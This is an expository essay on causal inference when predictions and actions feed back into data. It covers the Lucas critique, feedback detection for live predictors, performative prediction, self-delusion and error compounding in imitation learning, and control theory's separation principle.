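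A regression of room temperature on both the furnace setting and the outside temperature correctly estimates an effect of one degree for each, but only because the owner makes mistakes in setting the furnace. On two mornings with the same outside temperature, slightly different settings lead to slightly different room temperatures, so the errors act as a small accidental experiment. After 400 mornings, the standard error of the furnace's estimated effect would be 0.05. If the owner never made a mistake, the furnace setting would be an exact function of the outside temperature, and the regression would fail for the same reason it does with u(t) = −0.7·y(t). The estimates would also be wrong if the errors were related to something that affects the room but is missing from the log.

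Many methods for inferring causes from data assume "faithfulness", which means that causally linked variables are also statistically dependent. The usual justification is that two effects are unlikely to cancel exactly by chance, but engineers design regulators to produce this cancellation.

The post notes that the cancellation fails if the owner compensates for only 0.999 of the outside temperature. In the example above, however, the resulting correlation between outside and room temperature would be about 0.007. A correlation that small would take about 80,000 mornings, or more than two centuries, to be two standard errors from zero.

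### The Lucas critique

The economist Milton Friedman compared a central bank to a thermostat. If the bank offsets every disturbance to prices, its actions will show little correlation with inflation, however powerful they are. Economists have fewer ways around this problem than engineers do. Gustavsson and colleagues observe that engineers can often choose an industrial regulator freely, but that the feedback in economic systems cannot be manipulated.

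In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection, now known as the Lucas critique, to the way governments used statistical models to compare policies. People base decisions about prices, wages and investment partly on what they expect the government to do. The coefficients that economists estimate under one policy therefore partly reflect that policy, and may change when the policy does.

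For example, suppose that output rises above its normal level by half a percentage point for each point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. The central bank has aimed for 2% inflation for years, with random misses, and everyone expects 2%. The record then shows, on average,

output above normal = 0.5 × inflation − 1.

An adviser who trusts this equation predicts that aiming for 5% inflation will raise output by 1.5%. But people will come to expect 5%, and output will return to normal. The −1 in the equation was −0.5 times the old expected inflation rate, so it combined the policy with people's response to it, much as a − bk combines the regulator with the machine.

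Random variation reveals more in the machine's case than in the central bank's. Adding a random signal to the machine's input identifies b, and with it the effect of any new gain. The central bank's misses are already random, and they correctly identify the effect of a surprise, but not what will happen once people know about a new target.

One way to repair the model is to include expectations in the state. Output then depends on inflation and expected inflation by a rule that can stay fixed, and a second rule describes how people form expectations from past inflation and announcements. Lucas wanted economists to model people's preferences and the available technology, which he thought a change of policy would not affect. But data from a single policy cannot show whether a quantity assumed to be fixed would stay the same under another policy.

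### A live predictor measuring its own influence

The operator of a prediction service can experiment much more easily than a central bank can, because the service issues many forecasts and small changes to them do little harm. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) proposes a method based on such changes. Its hypothetical example is a search engine with a classifier that predicts whether a result is news. The classifier has learned that news results get many clicks. Once the search engine starts featuring the results the classifier favours, they get more clicks, which raises the classifier's next predictions.

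A correlation between today's and tomorrow's predictions is not evidence of a feedback loop, since a result that really is news will probably look like news on both days. Wager and colleagues define feedback as the difference between tomorrow's prediction, given what the service published today, and the prediction it would have made tomorrow if it had published nothing. Nobody can observe both, so they add a small random number ν to each prediction before publishing it, then regress the next day's predictions on these numbers. The noise is independent of everything else, so it can be correlated with later predictions, beyond chance, only if published predictions influence later ones.

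In the linear case, raising a published prediction by 1 raises the next one by β. The estimate of β is the covariance between the next prediction and the noise, divided by the variance of the noise. For n independent examples, its standard error is approximately

(standard deviation of the next prediction) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n).

This has the same form as the formula for the regulator with an added signal. Halving the noise quadruples the number of examples the operator needs.

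The operator can estimate β more precisely by first subtracting what today's prediction already implies about tomorrow's. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for predictions and 0.1 for the noise, and there are 100,000 examples. The standard error of β is then about 0.063. If the subtraction reduces the standard deviation of tomorrow's prediction from 2 to 0.5, the standard error falls to about 0.016. A true β of 0.05 would be fairly easy to distinguish from zero only with the smaller standard error.

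Wager and colleagues also allow for curves and jumps in the feedback, since a search engine might feature a result only when its prediction passes a threshold. They tested this version in a pilot on a classifier in use in a search engine, with about 100,000 data points from historical logs. They fitted the classifier on half the data and simulated feedback on the other half, using about six rules that raised certain features after a high prediction. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, although the fit was not perfect and the researchers had specified where to expect a jump. In six further simulations, including one with no feedback, the estimates were close to the truth.

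The pilot shows that the method can find feedback that researchers have planted in realistic data, but not that the live classifier had any. Added noise reveals how the effects of different published predictions compare, but not how publishing a prediction compares with publishing none, so Wager and colleagues had to set the overall level of the feedback curve arbitrarily. The method also measures only a predictor's influence on its own later predictions. If a traffic forecast diverted thousands of drivers from a bridge today without changing any of the inputs to tomorrow's forecast, β would be zero.

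### Learning from recorded predictions

Can an organisation learn the effect of its predictions without experimenting, from records it already has? Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study this for predictions about people, such as a lender's forecast of missed payments. A high forecast may lead the lender to charge more interest, which makes missed payments more likely. The aim is to estimate

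E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected outcome Y for a person with features x if the lender sets the prediction to ŷ. This would tell the lender what a new model would do before deploying it.

A lender usually computes the prediction from the features by a fixed formula. Suppose a person's missed payments, Y, average 2x + 0.5ŷ, where x measures the person's debts and ŷ is the lender's prediction. If the lender's formula is ŷ = 2x, every record fits Y = 3x plus noise, but also Y = 1.5ŷ plus noise, or any weighted average of the two. The records therefore cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the debts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the effect of a deterministic prediction is not identifiable without further assumptions. The lender's formula corresponds to the regulator with a fixed gain.

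They then describe three situations in which ordinary supervised learning, with the recorded prediction as an extra input, can find the effect:

- The lender's predictions include some randomness, so that people with the same features receive different predictions. The data then support conclusions about any new model whose predictions for each kind of person lie within the range that the old model sometimes produced.
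- The lender's formula is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. If the formula is ŷ = 2x + x², outcomes average 3x + 0.5x². As long as the direct effect of debt is linear, the x² term can come only from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is 0.5. The argument fails if x² might also affect payments directly. The delayed regulator had the same weakness.
- The predictions are discrete, such as "low risk" and "high risk", while the features vary continuously. Two people on either side of the cut-off are nearly identical, so a jump in outcomes there reveals the effect of the label. Applying the result to people far from the cut-off requires the assumption that the label has the same effect on everyone.

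Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions using features from census data on income and a simulated effect of predictions on outcomes, with 200,000 samples in most experiments. They trained models on data from one predictor and tested them on data from a very different one. When the predictions were randomised (even slightly), more complicated than the direct effect, or discrete, including them as an input made the models about as accurate as models trained on the new predictor's own data.

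When none of the conditions held, including the prediction as an input made the results worse. The lender's example shows why. Suppose the fitted model puts all the weight on the prediction, so that Y = 1.5ŷ, as the model in the experiment did. If the lender then adopts a new formula that predicts 0 for everyone, the fitted model forecasts no missed payments, whereas the true average is 2x. A model that ignores predictions and uses Y = 3x fits the old records equally well, but its error under the new formula would be half as large.

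These results also assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, so they do not cover a forecast that changes how neighbours or competitors behave. They also assume that the prediction does not change people's features, as it would if applicants paid off small debts to improve their scores. The effect on outcomes is therefore only part of the distribution map, the function from a deployed model to the data it produces.

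Organisations would also have to record the predictions that people received. All of these methods need that information, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that benchmark data sets rarely include it. Randomising is the most reliable of the three routes, but in lending it would mean charging some applicants more interest by chance, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation is currently an obstacle. A lender that sorts applicants with a cut-off could still compare those just above it with those just below.

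## What goes wrong when predictions are used as actions

A model trained on records of an expert at work, such as a driver's steering or a trader's orders, predicts the expert's next action. An engineer can also use the model to replace the expert, by carrying out whatever action it predicts. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The model's formula stays the same, but its actions now affect later observations and become part of the history from which it predicts.

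### The prize-or-frog problem

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from a long record of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the record omits what the expert knew.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the expert opens. The model predicts this process as well as anyone could without knowing θ. It gives each box a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, which is correct because the expert opens box 1 only when the prize is there.

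Now suppose the model makes the choice. It picks box 1, effectively at random, adds this choice to its history and predicts the contents. The calculation is the same as before, so it again predicts a prize with probability 1, as it would have for box 2. But the model chose without knowing θ, so the true probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

The correct calculation treats the choice as an intervention. Because do(a) cuts the link from θ to the choice, each value of θ keeps its probability of ½:

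P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, where the sum is over the two values of θ.

A longer record would not help, just as it did not help with the regulator at a single gain, because every entry would also fit a game in which both boxes contain a prize. The calculation also depends on knowing the causal order. If a host put the prize in the chosen box after the choice was made, the record would look the same, but a prediction of 1 would be correct.

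### Past actions in longer tasks

In a longer task, a learner can find out about θ from the results of its actions. Someone watching the expert for t steps would update by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | θ, hᵢ₋₁) · P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

Inside the product, the first factor is the expert's policy and the second is the response law. If the learner chose the actions itself, with only the history to go on, then each choice was equally probable under every value of θ. The policy factors therefore cancel, leaving

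P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, hᵢ₋₁, aᵢ).

Past actions are treated as interventions, so the fact that the learner chose them is not evidence about θ, as past observations are. The actions still matter because they determine how probable each observation was.

Ortega and colleagues apply both formulas to a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Each pull changes the odds that the chosen arm is the best one, compared with any other single arm:

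| Result of the pull | Own action as an intervention | Own action as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Odds × 3 | Odds × 18 |
| No payout | Odds ÷ 3 | Odds × 2 |

If the imitator counts its own actions as evidence, even an unsuccessful pull doubles the odds that the arm is the best one. After one such pull, its probability rises from 1/5 to 1/3, when it should fall to 1/13. The imitator therefore becomes more likely to pull the same arm again, whether or not the pull succeeds.

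Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with each formula. With actions treated as evidence, the imitator settled on the best arm in one run and mostly pulled a wrong one in the other two, including one run where it chose the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20. With actions treated as interventions, it tried more arms early on, and in the last five rounds of the three runs it chose the best arm in 14 of 15 pulls. That rate should be lower in the long run, because the expert it copies chooses the best arm only 60% of the time.

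To choose its next action, the imitator averages the expert's policy over the possible values of θ, using the corrected probabilities as weights:

P(aₜ₊₁ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ) = Σ P(aₜ₊₁ | θ, hₜ) · P(θ | do(a₁, …, aₜ), o₁, …, oₜ), summing over θ.

An easy way to draw an action from this average is to draw one value of θ according to its current probability, then do what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, which statisticians had long used as a rule of thumb for balancing exploration against reward. At first the draws vary widely, so the imitator explores. As evidence accumulates, most draws give the true θ, and under broad conditions the imitator's policy converges to the expert's.

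The same reasoning applies to language models, whose actions are words. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that guesses that a research paper's author is called Maxwell. When a person writes a name like this, it is evidence that they knew who wrote the paper. If the model treats its own guess as the same kind of evidence, it will take Maxwell to be the author from then on.

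### When imitation is safe

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause that affected both the expert's actions and the observations but is missing from the learner's history. If the learner can see θ in the prize-or-frog problem, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The difference is also small when the observations soon reveal θ, for example when a user's opening message makes the task clear.

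Predictions can also be safely used as actions when the task is fully observed and the expert's policy is stationary. The current state then contains everything that affects the expert's choice and what happens next, and the expert applies the same rule at every step. For example, a model that learned the thermostat's switching rule from the log of the heated room could replace the thermostat, because the thermostat responded only to the logged temperature.

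An expert often has information that the imitator lacks. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes an imitator that cannot see its true orientation and has only a compass, whose reading also depends on the wind. Any variable that the expert used and the imitator cannot see may be a hidden common cause. The demonstrations then follow a different distribution from the one produced by carrying out the imitator's policy.

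Inputs that record the expert's own actions can also mislead a learner. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a well-known example in which a driving model's inputs include the brake indicator on the dashboard. When the expert brakes for a hazard, the indicator turns on, and the expert usually keeps braking for a while. The model may therefore learn to brake whenever the indicator is on. If it does, it will keep braking once it starts, because its own braking keeps the indicator on.

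Ortega and colleagues suggest a method they call counterfactual teaching for cases where an expert is available during training. The learner chooses an action and continues from its result, but the expert, who knows θ, also reveals what they would have done. The training loss depends on the probability that the learner gave to the expert's action. Because the learner's own actions do not depend on θ, training teaches it to give them no weight as evidence about θ.

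Recorded demonstrations cannot generally replace this expert. If the learner chooses a different action from the one in the record, the record does not show what would have happened next. Another record might begin with the learner's action, but it may come from a task with a different θ. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from such records requires assumptions about the hidden cause. In 2021 they considered building these assumptions into training an open problem.

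### Predicting a less competent successor

A model can also choose badly when nothing about the task is hidden. Many systems imitate a group of people or programs, some good and some bad, and use the model to predict what someone who succeeded would do. Douglas and colleagues use a game to show why this can fail. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

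Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only if they choose two more, which happens with probability ¼. Those who start with a heart win with probability ½, so only one in three winners started with a diamond. A model that imitates winners therefore starts with a diamond one time in three, even though it would always win from there by choosing two more diamonds.

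The prediction about past winners is accurate, but the model's first move is poor because it reflects how the random players would have continued, not how the model itself would. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. The hidden variable is now the policy that will make the later moves.

Retraining the model on its own successful games corrects this. In the first set of such games, every diamond start leads to a win, so diamonds make up a larger share of the winning starts than of all starts. Each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

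| Policy | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Imitates winners among them | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Retrained once | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Retrained twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Retrained three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy in any fully observed task with finitely many states, actions and steps and a win-or-lose result at the end. The proof requires the original policy to give every action a nonzero probability in every state. If no player in the training data ever chose three diamonds, there would be no games with that choice to retrain on. Keeping only the winning games is already a simple form of learning from reward.

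Retraining removes self-delusion for a different reason, which is that θ no longer influences the choice. If the model opens boxes and records what it finds, half of the new entries will show a frog. A model fitted to these entries will correctly predict a prize with probability ½. It will still find the prize only half the time, since it lacks the expert's information. If an engineer instead mixed equal numbers of old and new entries without marking who chose each box, the model would predict a prize with probability ¾.

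The correction comes from the boxes, not from the model's output. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text goes back into its training data without such correction, that text will only confirm the model's mistakes.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on two small games. In one, a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct positions in every game. The correct positions of the other five varied, and only the experts in the training data knew them. The researchers measured self-delusion by how far the model's predicted chance of the lock opening was from the true chance. Retraining reduced this measure from 1.39 to 0.18, but the model's success rate barely changed, from 16% to 17%.

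The other game was noughts and crosses against a random opponent. The average score of a model that imitated winners rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when moving first after two rounds of retraining, counting a draw as half a win. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theorem guarantees only that it disappears in the limit.

### How small errors compound

Even with no hidden cause and one consistent expert, an imitator will make mistakes. If a driving model drifts towards the edge of the road, it receives camera images that are rare in the expert's records, so its next action is less reliable.

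*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to estimate the loss from imitation errors. Suppose the imitator makes an error with probability ε at each step and never recovers, losing one point at that step and every later one. If the task has H steps, an imitator that first errs at step t loses H − t + 1 points. For small ε, the expected loss is about εH²/2. With ε = 0.001, the loss is about 4.9 points over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the horizon almost quadruples it. An imitator that recovered after each error would lose only 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

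Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classical bound of this kind in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra restate it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) and note that a task with only three states can reach the quadratic rate.

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed an interactive remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The imitator acts, and an expert labels every state it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineer adds these examples to the data, retrains the imitator and repeats the process. This way, the imitator learns what to do after its own mistakes.

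DAgger's guarantee replaces H² with μH, where μ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over afterwards. If a car can always steer back to its lane, μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to the horizon H. But μ may be as large as H when one mistake can send the car off a cliff, and the guarantee is then no better than H².

DAgger resembles counterfactual teaching, in which an expert also labels the learner's own histories. But a learner that already predicts the expert perfectly gains little from DAgger, whereas self-delusion remains however good the predictions are. In the prize-or-frog problem, for example, the model predicts the expert as well as its information allows and is still wrong about its own choice.

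### When the horizon matters less, and when it matters more

Foster and colleagues show that ordinary behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth if it uses log-loss, the usual loss for training language models. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the expert's action, added up over all steps. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and the expert's policy is one of |Π| candidates available to the learner. With n demonstrations and a maximum total reward of R, the imitator's expected shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

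8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.085, regardless of how many steps the task has. If each step can earn one point, then R equals the horizon H, and the bound grows in proportion to H.

The proof considers whole runs instead of single steps. The imitator's run matches the expert's until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. A run with a disagreement can lose at most R. Training with log-loss limits the chance of any disagreement during a run, however long it is. Step-by-step estimates such as εH²/2 are calculated with a fixed error rate as the horizon grows, but longer demonstrations can give the learner more examples of the same rule.

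The result depends on several conditions. One rule must govern all steps, as one set of weights does in a language model. If the expert may follow an unrelated rule at every step, the number of candidates grows so fast that the quadratic rate returns. This is consistent with *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which proves that no algorithm can beat this rate without further assumptions. DAgger can still help when the rules are unrelated. If the expert sometimes acts at random, the number of demonstrations required can also grow with H², unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Foster and colleagues found that horizon had no effect on performance in a simulated walking task, and that performance in an Atari game improved slightly as the horizon grew. Their results for language generation were similar but less clear-cut.

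The problem returns in a worse form when actions are continuous. A model can choose the same chess move as an expert, but it will almost never choose exactly the same steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such mismatches can matter even in stable systems, where the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. They construct tasks with a smooth, deterministic expert in which any smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error when it acts than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

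The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the demonstrations, each with an expert whose corrections would destabilise the other system. As a simple illustration, suppose y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + b·u(t). The rule u(t) = −0.7·y(t) gives y(t+1) = −0.2·y(t) when b = 1, so deviations quickly vanish. When b = −1, it gives y(t+1) = 1.2·y(t), so deviations grow by 20% at every step. Setting u(t) = 0 would keep both systems stable, but it would not imitate either expert.

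Simchowitz and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this problem. The imitator can carry out several actions before observing the state again, or use a diffusion policy, which generates actions by a more complex random process. Both methods reduced the accumulated error in simulations of one of their difficult systems, although random or zero inputs eventually did better than any learned policy. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also solve the problem, much as a random signal made the regulator's record informative. If the system is unstable without control, however, no method that learns only from the expert's records can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

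### Tests on current sequence models

Language models can make more mistakes when their earlier answers contain mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors rose, even though a turn counted as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, whether or not that total was right.

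Larger models performed better with long histories but remained sensitive to errors in them. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not sensitive to these errors, even when every previous answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern, or that they may depend less on earlier turns because their previous reasoning is no longer in their context.

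In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, count records as it processed them, then added 10 to the count in one of its earlier answers. The model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The test covers only one small model, and continuing from the last written number is a natural way to count. Still, it shows that an outside observation can correct an error preserved in the model's own history.

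Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) adapted DAgger to software agents, which search through code, edit it and run tests over many turns. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, they let a student model begin each task and had a stronger model take over at a random turn. They trained the student only on the stronger model's part of successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the relative improvement over plain imitation was 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

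Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original method. The student and teacher took turns at random, and the student acted more often as training went on. The teacher labelled every state they reached. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the same benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the gains were 1 and 3 points.

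Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a student on its own runs, even only the successful ones, could make it considerably worse. Some successful runs contained long loops in which the student read the same files again and again, and training reinforced this behavior. The convergence theorem of Douglas and colleagues assumes that each retrained model matches the successful runs exactly, but a real model trained on a limited sample does not.

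In all four studies, the model had the information it needed or the same history as its teacher. The studies therefore test sensitivity to past errors and drift away from the expert's states, but not self-delusion caused by an expert's hidden knowledge. The padlock experiment tests for such self-delusion, but only with a very small model.

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

The imitator in the prize-or-frog problem assigns a probability to each of its actions before choosing one. Philosophers disagree about whether a person can do this while deciding what to do. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977), Wolfgang Spohn argued that a decision model should not contain the agent's probabilities for the acts under consideration. Isaac Levi defended a similar view, known by the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

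One argument for this view starts from the idea that the bets a person will accept reveal their probabilities. Suppose Anna is choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth €1 more to her. She would accept a bet on coffee that costs €95 and pays €100, because she can order coffee and gain €5. This suggests that she thinks coffee is at least 95% likely. But she would refuse a bet on coffee that costs 10 cents and pays 60 cents, because a gain of 50 cents is not worth giving up tea for. This suggests that she thinks coffee is at most 17% likely. Whether she accepts a bet depends on how much she can gain by ordering coffee, so her bets do not reveal a probability.

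Spohn and Levi also argued that probabilities for one's own acts would be useless. To choose between tea and coffee, Anna needs to know what would follow from each, not how likely she is to order either. Levi added that she cannot regard a choice as open while predicting what she will choose. He criticised causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their expected effects, for requiring such predictions.

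James Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, replied that causal decision theory does not require agents to predict their own actions, and that the betting argument depends on a faulty account of how to measure belief. A bet that changes Anna's order measures her expectations badly, but she may still have them. Joyce agreed that these beliefs do not justify her choice, but thought they help to cause it, because believing that one has decided to do something tends to make the belief true.

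Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, found that neither the betting argument nor the argument from uselessness ruled out self-prediction. Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, went further and defended it as rational. If Anna has ordered tea on nine of her last ten visits, a waiter can reasonably think she will probably order it again. On Hájek's view, Anna can think so too while reading the menu.

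In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Yang Liu and Huw Price (2020) argue that much of the dispute is about words. Joyce holds that a deliberating agent may disregard her evidence about what she is likely to do, since her decision will settle the matter. Liu and Price think this is essentially what Levi's side meant by saying that deliberation crowds out prediction. The two sides differ over whether to call the agent's attitude to her upcoming act a belief or an intention.

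They also differ on the evidential role of an act. Spohn and Levi hold that an act still under deliberation has no probability, so the agent cannot use it as evidence about its causes. Ortega and colleagues point out that control engineers usually work the same way, treating an action as a label that selects a distribution rather than as a random variable. Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek hold that the act can have a probability and be correlated with other facts, but that whether this correlation should affect the choice is a separate question. The corrected imitator gives each box a probability of ½ but learns nothing about the prize from its own choice, which shows that an agent can assign its act a probability without treating the act as evidence.

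Treating a choice as an intervention assumes that only the history connects the choice to the prize. Suppose Anna opens a box on a hunch, and her hunches are right 60% of the time. Her choice is evidence about where the prize is. A calculation that treats the choice as an intervention and ignores the hunch would put her chance of a prize at 50% instead of 60%. If she includes the hunch in the history as an observation, she gets 60% whether she treats the choice as an intervention or as evidence, because the choice adds no information beyond the hunch.

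## How control and reinforcement learning choose among processes

A decision-maker who treats actions as interventions can compare what would follow from each action. In a choice between two boxes, this means comparing two outcomes. A controller that acts at every step has to compare whole policies. Each policy produces its own process, so choosing a policy determines which process will occur.

### Markov decision processes

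The standard model of this choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a) for each step. The transition function is a response law in which the next state depends on the history only through the current state and action.

A policy π(a | s) that depends only on the current state turns the MDP into an ordinary random process with no choices left in it. If that process settles down, the long-run share of time in each state, d(s), satisfies

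d(s′) = Σ d(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a), summing over s and a.

This is the stationary distribution that the policy induces. The average reward per step is then

J(π) = Σ d(s) · π(a | s) · r(s, a).

The policy affects J both through the actions and through d, so data collected under one policy does not directly show how well another would perform.

For example, a machine might earn 1 point for each step it runs and, while running, break with probability 0.2 a step. If left alone, a broken machine recovers with probability 0.1 a step. In the long run, breakdowns must be as frequent as recoveries, so the share of time running, p, satisfies 0.2p = 0.1(1 − p), which gives p = 1/3. Repair raises the chance of recovery to 0.8 a step but subtracts 0.5 points for each step the machine is broken.

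| | Left alone | Repaired when broken |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery per step | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Share of time running | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Average repair cost per step | 0 | 0.1 |
| Average reward per step | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Repair would remain worthwhile until its penalty reached about 2.33 points for each broken step, more than twice the reward for a step of running. The machine runs a third of the time only while its owner leaves it alone, so a forecast fitted under that policy fails under another, as with the heated room.

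### Evaluating a policy and improving it

In reinforcement learning, policy evaluation estimates how well a given policy performs, and control looks for the best policy. Evaluation is a prediction problem because a fixed policy produces a fixed process.

Let v be the extra long-run reward the owner can expect if the machine is running now rather than broken. If the owner leaves the machine alone, a step with the machine broken earns nothing but has a 0.1 chance of gaining v, while a step with it running earns 1 but has a 0.2 chance of losing v. In each state, the reward plus the expected gain or loss must equal the average reward J, so J = 0.1v = 1 − 0.2v. This gives v = 3.33 and J = 0.33.

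The owner can use this prediction to improve the policy. With v = 3.33, leaving a broken machine alone is worth 0.1 × 3.33 = 0.33, while repairing it is worth −0.5 + 0.8 × 3.33 = 2.17, so the owner switches to repair. Evaluating the new policy gives J = −0.5 + 0.8v = 1 − 0.2v, so v = 1.5 and J = 0.70. Leaving the machine alone would now be worth only 0.15, so no further change helps. Alternately evaluating and improving a policy is called policy iteration. An owner who counted only the current step's reward would never repair the machine, because repair has an immediate cost and no immediate benefit.

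Many learning systems evaluate and improve their policies at the same time, using data from their own actions. Suppose a learner leaves the machine alone for 1,000 steps and then repairs it for 1,000. In the combined record the machine runs about 57% of the time, which matches neither policy. If the learner hasn't recorded its actions, recovery after a breakdown also seems to become more likely halfway through. Recording them shows that the chance of recovery is 0.1 without repair and 0.8 with repair throughout.

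Some quantities remain nonstationary even when actions are recorded. The value v, for example, falls from 3.33 to 1.5 because it depends on what the learner will do after later breakdowns. Igl and colleagues described how an improving policy changes the states a learner visits. The correct predictions for those states can change too.

### When estimation and control separate

Most controllers do not observe the state exactly. Suppose a machine follows

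x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) + noise,

and a sensor reports x(t) plus an error. The noise and the sensor error are independent and Gaussian, each with variance 1. The aim is to minimise a quadratic cost, such as the average of x² plus some multiple of u². Engineers call this a linear–quadratic–Gaussian (LQG) problem.

They can solve it in two parts. They find the best gain K as if the state were visible, which gives the rule u = −Kx. They also build a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate x̂ of the state from each new reading. The controller uses u = −Kx̂. According to the separation principle, no other rule based on the same readings has a lower expected cost. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that replacing the state with its estimate is also called certainty equivalence.

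The principle works because the controller knows its own input. The state moves to 1.2x + u + noise, and the filter predicts 1.2x̂ + u. Subtracting one from the other removes u, so the action has no effect on the size of the estimation error. In this example, the error variance after each reading settles at about 0.66 whatever the gain:

| Gain K | Variance of the estimation error | Variance of the state |
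|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 2.38 |
| 1.2 | 0.66 | 1.95 |

If the objective does not penalize inputs, the best gain is 1.2. The policy changes the series the filter tracks, but not the filter's accuracy.

This is harder to prove rigorously than the subtraction makes it look, because the controls and the observations depend on each other. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) notes that a nonlinear control rule makes the state non-Gaussian, which some early treatments overlooked.

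A weaker kind of separation holds much more widely. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a controller in which an estimator computes the probability of each possible state from the history, and an actuator uses those probabilities to choose an action. Dividing the controller this way need not reduce performance. But the actuator may need the full set of probabilities, not just a best estimate, and the best action may depend on how it will affect later estimates.

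### Actions that also gather information

Certainty equivalence can fail if the input affects the sensor. Suppose a state x has mean 0 and variance 4. The controller adds u to it, then receives a reading equal to u times the new state, plus noise of variance 1. It can then make a second correction. The cost is the square of the state after each move, so the expected total is

4 + u² + 4/(1 + 4u²).

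The estimate of x is 0, so a certainty-equivalent controller sets u = 0. The reading is then pure noise, so the second correction achieves nothing and the total loss is 8. With u = 0.87 or −0.87, the first move makes the state slightly worse on average, but the reading is informative and the total loss falls to 5.75. The loss has a local maximum at u = 0, so a small move in either direction would reduce it.

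*Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (2025) and *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyse systems of this kind. The second finds that the LQG controller can be optimal, suboptimal, or even at a local maximum of the cost. Engineers often handle nonlinear systems by repeatedly linearising around the current estimate, but here that leads back to the same LQG controller after one step.

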